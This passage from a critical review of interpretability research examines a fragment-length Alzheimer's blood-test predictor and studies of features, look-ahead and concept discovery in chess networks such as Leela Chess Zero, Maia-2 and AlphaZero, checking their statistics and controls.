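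The 11 measures also differ from the quantity in the label. The researchers replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions to reduce the effect of differences between sample batches. The predictor therefore depends on which regions have relatively short fragments, while the nine features correlate with the length of individual fragments.

### Results on a second cohort

With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some will look useful by chance. Even if none were related to Alzheimer's, about 50 would separate the 40 patients from the 41 controls with an AUROC of at least 0.65 in one direction or the other. AUROC is the same as AUC in the X-ray studies, and guessing gives 0.5. Repeated sampling from the same 81 people doesn't solve the problem, because a chance pattern among them will reappear in most samples.

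*The dangers of data double dipping in assessing the classification accuracies*, a 2026 preprint on Alzheimer's blood tests, warns that using the same data to build and evaluate a predictor can make it look more accurate than it is. Goodfire therefore tested the predictor on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate cohort that differed in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in sample collection and sequencing. The researchers applied the same selection process to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

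| Measures in the predictor | AUROC on second cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length result is better than guessing, but the interval allows anything from a nearly useless test to an excellent one. Suppose the second cohort had 12 patients and 13 controls, giving the predictor 156 patient-control pairs to rank. If one patient fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC would drop by 13/156, or 0.08. That is more than the gap between 0.78 and 0.84, so the study can't show that adding the other measures helps.

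The evidence that length works better than methylation is also weak. Their intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, particularly when both predictors scored the same people, but the study gives no interval for the difference. Methylation may also work better when measured differently. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* (2025) reports that one group used methylation to pick out DNA in blood that came from neurons, and correctly identified everyone with Alzheimer's in its sample.

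Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* gives the full Pleiades model's AUROC as 0.82 and describes the combined predictor as approaching that level. But the 0.82 comes from the original Pleiades preprint and may have been measured on different people. The intervals are also so wide that the two scores could be close even if the simple predictor missed much of what the model uses.

Goodfire also ran the final predictor on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). The researchers think this suggests the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to all neurodegenerative disease. But the predictor might also have failed because the samples were prepared differently. If the dataset had included some Alzheimer's patients, it would have shown whether the predictor still worked on samples prepared that way.

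### Disease or sample handling

The study acknowledges that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because of the disease itself, a confounder or an artefact of data collection. Artefacts are a serious concern because fragment lengths depend on what happens to blood both before and after staff draw it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, review several causes:

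- The type of collection tube and the delay before a laboratory separates the plasma can change fragment lengths. In one common type of tube, a long delay adds DNA from white blood cells.
- Freezing and thawing can affect how well the DNA survives, although the evidence on repeated cycles is mixed.
- Half an hour after a meal, healthy people have more fragments of 70–150 base pairs and fewer of 151–250. After two hours, the pattern reverses.

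If patients gave blood at a clinic after breakfast and controls gave it at a research centre before lunch, the predictor could partly detect how recently people had eaten. This would be the same kind of confounding as in the X-ray studies. *Confounding by geography and anticoagulant compromises proposed ALS diagnostic model and biomarkers* (Kornilov, 2025) argues that a proposed blood test for ALS, a disease of the nerves that control muscles, similarly reflected in part where people lived and which chemical kept their blood samples from clotting.

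Ranking the regions within each person protects against some of these problems. If the average fragment lengths in three regions are 150, 160 and 170 base pairs, a tube that shortens every fragment by five base pairs doesn't change their order. But if a delay lengthens fragments only in the first region, raising its average from 150 to 165, the first two regions swap places. Extra DNA from white blood cells could have this uneven effect, because the researchers chose regions where cell types differ, and some of the 11 measures come from regions associated with immune cells.

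The second cohort also helps, because an artefact that occurred only in the first would not improve predictions in the second, though an artefact common to both still could.

A much better test would be to collect blood from people with memory problems before anyone knew their diagnosis, using the same tubes, time limits and fasting rules for everyone. Researchers would then apply the existing predictor without changing its measures or weights. If it still worked, differences in sample handling could not explain the result. Researchers could also split each sample, process one half immediately and the other after a delay, and check whether the delay changes the 11 measures as much as Alzheimer's seems to.

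Even then, fragment length might track a drug that patients take or another illness they often have. The researchers found plausible Alzheimer's genes near the selected regions, but they had started with regions from relevant cell types. To judge how surprising the finding is, they would need to know how often such genes lie near the regions they didn't select.

### Earlier evidence and larger studies

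Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model on its *Life Sciences* page. But the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's was not entirely new. Liu and colleagues cite a small exploratory study from 2020 in which patients had similar total amounts of DNA in their blood but less of it at about 166 and 500 base pairs. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) found no significant difference in median length between 35 patients (167 base pairs) and 35 controls (165), but it compared whole samples, so it doesn't contradict a difference in particular regions. Goodfire claims more narrowly that nobody had systematically studied fragment patterns in Alzheimer's and that interpretability helped the researchers choose what to test.

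Goodfire sells interpretability services, and Prima Mente develops the model and hopes to use it for diagnosis. Their commercial interest in the result makes independent testing more important, but no outside group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique yet.

A larger study, SANDBOX, could provide the necessary data. MediWales, a Welsh life-sciences network, reports that Prima Mente is sponsoring the study and Imperial College London is leading it, and that it is enrolling 1,000 people referred by their family doctors for memory problems. According to the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* summary, the study will test blood markers, including p-tau217 and epigenetic markers, alongside digital tests of thinking and memory. The trade publication GEN describes Pleiades as already in use at 15 UK sites, although NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page lists the Edinburgh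 site as still being set up, with a start date of September 2026.

Because everyone enters SANDBOX before diagnosis, differences in handling between patients and controls should be smaller than in a study that recruits the two groups separately. If about half of the 1,000 participants turned out to have Alzheimer's, an AUROC of 0.78 would have an interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.81. The comparison would also be harder and more realistic, since many participants without Alzheimer's would have other causes of memory loss. But the public summaries don't mention fragment length, so SANDBOX will test this predictor only if Prima Mente fixes the 11 measures and their weights in advance and publishes how they perform.

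## Leela Chess Zero features checked against the rules of chess

Labels are easier to test in chess because its rules are exact, whereas researchers need blood from new patients to find out what the Alzheimer's predictor detects. A researcher can write a label such as "square where the queen can give checkmate" as a short program and run it on thousands of positions. Chess engines can also verify whether a sequence of moves wins.

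Most of this research concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that suggests them. The studies below mainly examine the network alone, which chooses a move without searching. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can see which square a feature fires on. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of network helped Leela beat Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine, in several tournaments. The researchers also studied features in a related network. They couldn't make sense of some features from the top-activating positions alone, but understood them after seeing which squares activated them.

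### Labels written as programs

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split every layer of the Leela network BT4 into features. Each of its 15 layers has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. They trained transcoders for the feed-forward parts. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a part's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input, so its features represent steps in the computation. For the attention parts, they trained a similar network whose features also show which squares the information came from. Each part has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square, for a total of about 490,000 features across the network.

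The researchers looked at the squares that activated a feature most strongly, proposed a label and wrote it as a rule. They counted the feature as active on a square if its activation there exceeded 10% of the feature's maximum. Precision and recall mean the same as for the protein features, except that recall counts individual squares instead of whole regions. The table gives six of the 21 published rules, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

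| Label | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square that the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Target square of the network's preferred move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Possible exchange of queens | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the one the player's king is on | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |

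Suppose a sample contains 1,000 squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. The checkmate-threat feature fires on 100 of them and on about 49 other squares. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are too broad or to feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of a concept. Either way, the label is incomplete, because the label alone would lead someone to expect the feature to fire on the other 900 squares too.

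The 49 false positives may be weak, meaningless activations, as the researchers suggest. But the feature is in the second layer, where the network has done little of the computation needed to determine whether the king can escape. The feature may respond to a simpler pattern that often accompanies a checkmate threat, such as a queen lined up with a square next to the king. To find out, a researcher could test the feature on thousands of computer-generated positions that have the same pattern but leave the king one escape square.

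Precision is also hard to interpret without knowing how common a pattern is. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature that fired at random would have a precision of 50% for that label. Checkmate threats are rare, so a precision of 67% for them is well above chance. The published table doesn't include these base rates.

### Judges weaker than the network

Three chess players rated how consistent each feature's activations were from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind of feature it was. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen where the information came from. The players also found the features fairly simple, rating complexity at 2.25 on average for transcoder features and 2.54 for attention features.

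The players had Elo ratings of at least 2100, 2000 and 1000. Elo measures playing strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. BT4 beat the strongest of the three 5–0 without using search, so some low consistency scores may reflect the players' limits.

The rules have the same limitation, because Lin and colleagues could write them only for features that someone could describe. The 21 published rules show that some labels are accurate, but they do not show what share of the 490,000 features people can understand. Language models could not label the features reliably, even when told where the pieces stood and which squares were active. Stronger players might recognise more of the patterns. Another team has tested whether grandmasters can learn unfamiliar concepts from the engine AlphaZero.

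### A missed checkmate

Lin and colleagues used their features to investigate a mistake by BT4. In one position, White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can capture a pawn on h7 and give checkmate. BT4 solves 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, but here it gave the winning move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that only gives check and 26.1% to another queen capture.

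To see which features influenced this choice, the researchers changed the activations $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,a\,d$$

where $a$ is a feature's strength and $d$ its direction. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature and setting it to −2 reverses it. As in the glycine test on ESM-2, the rest of the activations stay as they were, so reconstruction error can't explain the results.

| Change | Probability of checkmate move |
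|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features carrying information from the bishop to h7 | 23.4% |
| Reverse those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the "defended by opponent's rook" feature to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |

Copying the rook feature is a good test of its label. If the label is right, the network should treat h7 as defended and the capture as a mistake. The probability of the capture did fall, and features for a queen attack on h7 weakened or switched off. Any disturbance on h7 might lower the probability, so a useful control would be to copy an unrelated feature of similar strength. The drop to 0.7% is weaker evidence because reversing features can create activations that never occur in play.

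The pawn result is the most surprising because the g2 pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate, though it does protect White's queen. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluated its position as secure and overweighted defence. To test this, they reversed a feature that tracks whether the queen is protected. This raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 when they removed the pawn feature, so their explanation accounts for little of the effect.

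The network gives each move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Removing the pawn feature raised the checkmate move's score from 2.04 to 3.53, but it also lowered the pawn capture's score from 2.26 to −0.79 and the other queen capture's from 1.95 to −2.24. Even if the checkmate move's score had stayed at 2.04, its probability would have risen to almost 70%. The alternatives may really be worse without the pawn, so the change may partly be a sensible response to a different position. The experiment shows that the pawn affects the network's choice, but not why the network originally undervalued checkmate.

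### Evidence that Leela represents future moves

A strong player works out what will happen after a move, and Leela's network seems to do something similar. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported the first evidence of this, from an earlier Leela network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used chess puzzles with a known best line of play, so they knew which future moves to look for. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, to exclude those that simple rules of thumb might solve.

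They used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. **Change the board.** Make a small change, such as moving one piece, that greatly affects the strong network's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. **Record.** Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
3. **Replace.** Run it on the original board, but substitute the saved activations on one square in one layer.
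4. **Measure.** Calculate how much the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have fallen. A large fall means that the square held information the network needed.

The third move in a puzzle is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching the square where that move would end lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

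One attention head, a unit that passes information between squares, often carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. These results are strong evidence that the network represents the future move and uses it, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves.

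*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the search to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's target square mattered in most types of puzzle, but the evidence for the seventh was weak. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

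Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network was split between two good lines. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it considers both. But Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Correct moves that the network rejects

The network doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that each layer of the earlier Leela network would choose if later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the full network did not. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

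The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

To find out why the network rejected the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that measure concepts such as king safety and threats. They found that later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

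On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the share the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a larger gain than random directions produced. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering therefore does more than restore rejected answers, perhaps because it makes the network play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles. The study supports the idea that Leela can overvalue safety, but it used a different network from BT4 and doesn't show that overvaluing safety caused the missed checkmate.

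### Human concepts in early and late layers

Probes for human concepts might become less accurate in later layers if those layers develop concepts that people lack. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found such a decline in another chess transformer, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. The paper tested six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (strong squares for a knight), in positions labelled by experts. The best probes were about 80–85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. The paper concludes that the network's later representations become "alien".

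A more ordinary explanation is that the later layers discard information about the board as they select a move. Lin and colleagues found signs of this in BT4, where the influential features gradually concentrate on the start and target squares of the chosen move. Some of BT4's late features also match familiar concepts, such as squares where a queen or rook can give checkmate. The decline shows that the six concepts become harder to read, but not that unfamiliar concepts replace them. Lomasov and colleagues probed only four layers. Their most flexible probe was the least accurate overall, so a shortage of examples may also have limited the results.

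Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Probes trained on standard chess did 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points worse on these positions, with an average drop of 7.6. They argue that the network memorises familiar patterns instead of understanding the concepts. But a probe can also fail there because it learned a pattern specific to standard chess, even if the network represents the concept in both games.

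### A network that imitates weaker players

Maia-2 predicts the moves people would play, including their mistakes. It receives the players' ratings along with the position, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the network encodes less about a position when it imitates a beginner, or encodes the same information and uses it differently. The study used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings but the best move at high ones.

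Researchers wrote 172 chess concepts as rules and trained probes to detect each one at 11 rating levels. Accuracy was about 96% at every level. Probes trained at the highest level reached about 93% at the lowest, so the information had nearly the same form at both levels.

This is weaker evidence of chess knowledge than it seems, because 128 of the 172 concepts only compare the numbers of attackers and defenders of a piece on a particular square. That comparison depends on the board, which is the same at every rating, and Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any effect. A network could retain this information without being able to use it to choose good moves. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts don't cover plans lasting several moves.

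The researchers tested whether Maia-2's activations at low ratings could support better moves. The table shows how often Maia-2 found the best move when imitating players rated below 1200.

| Version of Maia-2 | Best move found |
|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% |
| Random SAE features strengthened | 16.3% |
| Concept-related SAE features strengthened | 42.7% |
| Output layer retrained on the highest rating only | 80.0% |
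| Output layer retrained on all ratings | 82.8% |

The output layer turns the final activations into a move, so retraining it leaves the information in those activations unchanged. The 80.0% result is particularly informative because the new layer was not trained on activations from low ratings. Steering barely changed the accuracy of the concept probes, which suggests that steering improved play without adding information that the probes measure.

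But the retrained layers had a narrower task than normal play. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions where the best move addresses that concept. A layer trained on threats to a piece on e4 could do well by usually moving or defending that piece. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original at most ratings. The researchers take this as evidence that each layer uses knowledge of its own concept, but a layer that had only learned to respond to one kind of threat would produce the same pattern. Training the same output layers on activations from an untrained network would show how much of the gain comes from the narrow task.

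Steering supports Jiao and colleagues' conclusion without retraining, though it recovers fewer of the best moves. Maia-2 seems to hold information at low ratings that could support stronger play. They note that this doesn't mean it deliberately hides its ability, and they have not shown that language models behave the same way.

The rating may also change which of a network's layers matter most. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) ablated the attention heads of Maia-3, Maia-2's successor, one at a time at ratings from 700 to 2500. The test moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once, which a program identified in real games. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece, in a network with eight layers. The depth also increased for blunders,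 though by less, even as the network became less likely to play them, so a rise in a move's probability can't explain the effect.

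## AlphaZero concepts taught to grandmasters

In the Leela studies, researchers could write rules only for features that someone could already describe. A group mostly from Google DeepMind tried to get past this limit with AlphaZero, the program that Leela reimplements. They searched its activations for chess concepts that people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's strongest players.

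Like Leela, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned by playing against itself, without training on human games.

### Probing for concepts people already have

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) began with familiar concepts. They defined a concept as a function that computes a number from a position, such as one that returns 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions and added the parts of the formula that an old version of Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They then trained linear probes to predict each function's output from the activations of AlphaZero's network, at every layer and at many stages of training.

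Many of the probes predicted little until about 32,000 training steps, then improved quickly. After that point, accuracy typically rose through the first ten of the network's 20 main blocks and then levelled off. Control probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels show that the rise comes from what the network learned to compute.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select a move or compute features outside their set of concepts. They can't use a probe to find out which, because training a probe requires a correct answer for every position. Those answers come from a function that someone has to write, and nobody can write one for a concept that people don't have.

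As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations eventually became less correlated with Stockfish's measure of threats. AlphaZero may have developed a better notion of a threat, or it may have stored the same one in a form that a linear probe can't read. A falling probe score is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a new concept. The declining scores that Lomasov and colleagues found in another chess network are ambiguous in the same way.

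A probe's errors can point to something that a definition misses. In 12 positions, a probe for Stockfish's overall score rated White much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula counts a queen that is still on the board, while AlphaZero's activations probably already reflected its loss. But the researchers recognised this pattern because chess players already know what losing a queen means.

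The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also describes a method that needs no list of concepts. It splits the activations into a small number of factors, some of which related to move selection. As with SAE features, someone still has to work out what each factor encodes.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find concepts that are not on any existing list. They write $M$ for machine knowledge and $H$ for human knowledge. Most interpretability research studies the overlap, $M \cap H$, but they looked for concepts in $M - H$, the machine knowledge that people lack. The study first appeared as the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

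Their best-known example of such knowledge is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong.

Schut and colleagues include in $M - H$ both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge that they do have. For example, a player may know what a queen sacrifice is but never consider one when the only reward is a slightly better position 20 moves later. Such a player may only need to change their idea of when a sacrifice is worth considering.

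To find positions where new concepts might appear, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. They then compared two versions from late in its training, both stronger than any human. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The researchers kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions chose different moves and the choice made a difference to the stronger version's evaluation. The stronger version probably learned any concepts it used in those positions late in training.

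### Contrasting chosen and rejected lines

In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a concept vector, a direction in the activations that is more strongly present along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. This vector is a feature in the sense used for SAEs, but it comes from one comparison instead of a dictionary.

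Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The concept vector $v$ solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde{T}$, usually $T - 5$, is the latest move at which a rejected line may branch off. The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, which is meant to remove anything irrelevant to the concept. If the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary.

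The problem as printed has a useless solution, since a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. The actual computation must exclude that solution, perhaps by requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1.

A small example with that margin shows how the method works. Suppose the activations have three entries:

| Move | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
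|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 0, −2) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ gives a difference of 1 at both moves, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. The vector $(0, 1, -0.5)$ also satisfies both constraints, but its absolute values sum to 1.5. The method therefore picks $(1, 0, 0)$, which uses only the first entry, the only one that is higher in the preferred line at both moves.

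Real activations have far more entries. The last layer before the network splits into move and evaluation outputs has 16,384, while comparing a ten-move line with five rejected lines gives at most 50 constraints. With so many numbers to adjust, some vector will almost always fit, even if no single idea lies behind the plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position.

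A vector that mostly tracks AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning should fit many comparisons, because that estimate is almost by definition higher along the preferred line. Such a vector would encode something real and important in AlphaZero's play, but it would not be a new chess concept.

### Checks on known concepts

The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had labelled. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut's (2025) doctoral thesis, describes the study in more detail. Depending on the layer, the constraints held on new data 95–99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 90–92% for strategic themes and 73–77% for Stockfish's concepts. Vectors for simple concepts came close to full accuracy with as few as ten examples.

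To check whether AlphaZero uses these concepts, the researchers also ran a steering test. They blended a concept vector into the activations:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the original activations to replace and $\beta$ scales the vector. They then counted how many puzzles the network solved. The puzzles came from a collection with 100 positions for each strategic theme. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve AlphaZero's score on that theme, and vectors that had done better on new data helped more.

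This supports the method but not the new concepts, because every theme in the collection has a human label. Schut reports no such test of the vectors the grandmasters later studied. A suitable test would subtract a new vector from AlphaZero's activations and check whether AlphaZero stops following the plan that the vector supposedly causes. If it still played the same moves, the vector might describe the plan without causing it.

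### The teachability filter

For a new concept, nobody can judge whether a vector makes sense. Schut and colleagues replaced that judge with a second network, reasoning that a real concept should help a student solve positions it hasn't seen. The test has four steps:

1. **Find examples.** From 30,000 positions in AlphaZero's games, select those in which the vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one at every move. The researchers call these positions prototypes.
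2. **Choose a student.** Take the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions.
3. **Teach.** Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. **Test.** Count how often student and teacher choose the same move on the remaining prototypes.

As a control, the researchers taught the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, students taught on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes over a small set of prototypes, these students agreed with the teacher as often as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of ordinary training.

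The control makes it unlikely that these vectors track only AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning. If they did, the prototypes would resemble any other positions with a clear best plan, and grandmasters would learn no more from them than from the random positions.

However, students taught on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than students taught on random positions did. The prototypes may be better chess lessons in general, perhaps because they contain clearer plans. Teaching a student on the prototypes of a different concept would be a stricter control.

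Schut's thesis tests whether a student taught one concept improves more on linked concepts, which tend to occur in the same positions, than on unlinked ones. After subtracting the gains of a student taught on random positions, the thesis still finds larger gains on linked concepts, so the lessons are at least partly specific. It shows this for two taught concepts, each compared with five linked and five unlinked ones.

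This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues give this figure when describing the rule for choosing a student, so it isn't clear how many vectors failed because teaching didn't work and how many because no earlier version qualified as a student.

The filter also favours concepts that are easy to teach. If AlphaZero encodes a concept that even its earlier versions can't learn from examples, the filter will discard it along with the noise. The study therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

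### The novelty filter

Schut and colleagues next needed evidence that people lack a concept. They collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, ran both sets through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In the last shared layer, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In the layer that produces moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions had nearly equal counts (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games), so the extra directions in AlphaZero's games don't seem to come from more varied positions.

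At least 412 directions in the last shared layer therefore occur in AlphaZero's sample but not in the human one. This difference alone doesn't show that they are concepts, because two samples of human games, such as those of attacking and defensive players, might also differ by hundreds of directions. Schut and colleagues report no such comparison.

They then scored each concept vector by how much better the directions from AlphaZero's games can rebuild it:

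$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $u_i^h$ and $u_i^a$ are directions from human games and AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of directions used. If the best combination of 50 human directions misses the vector by 0.40 and the best combination of 50 AlphaZero directions misses it by 0.35, the novelty score is 0.05. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

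The novelty filter is biased toward passing the vectors it tests. They all come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should reconstruct them slightly better than directions from human games, even when the concept is familiar, and any positive difference is enough to pass. Schut and colleagues could measure this bias by scoring vectors for well-known strategic themes found in AlphaZero's games. If most of those also passed, passing would be weak evidence of novelty.

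The score also compares the positions that arise in games, not what players understand. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely get to use it because their opponents know how to prevent it.

### Four grandmasters

The final test used four grandmasters, whom the published version describes as former and current world champions. According to Schut's thesis, three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. Each player studied three or four concepts, in three phases:

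1. **Baseline.** The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept.
2. **Learning.** The player saw the same puzzles again, now with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. **Test.** The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first and last phases. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

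The study reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total seems to count the learning phase separately, although that phase repeated the baseline puzzles, so each player probably saw only 24 to 32 different positions.

The preprint gave the scores as percentages, and the published version adds the counts. The last column below is this report's own calculation from those counts. It gives the probability that a player would do at least this well in the test phase if the lesson had no effect and only the random division of the puzzles mattered.

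| Grandmaster | Baseline | Test | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 21% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 33% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 44% |

The fourth player's result differs between the preprint and the published version. The preprint reports 44%, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles. The published table reports 7 of 15 but still lists an improvement of 6 percentage points, although the improvement with 15 puzzles is 9 points.

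Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, an improvement that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Much of this evidence comes from the first grandmaster, the only one whose improvement would be surprising on its own. Without that player's results, the probability is about 11%.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the 13 concepts separately. Players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error can't be right, because players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, and even the smallest spread that fits these results gives a standard error of about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement,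 but much weaker.

### A plan that one player learned to find

One grandmaster went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In a baseline puzzle, he or she moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5. Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

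The seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's pawn on h6, where it weakens the king's protection. In one line from AlphaZero's search, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad exchange. It leaves White with the better position if the pawn is on h6, but a lost one if the pawn is still on its original square.

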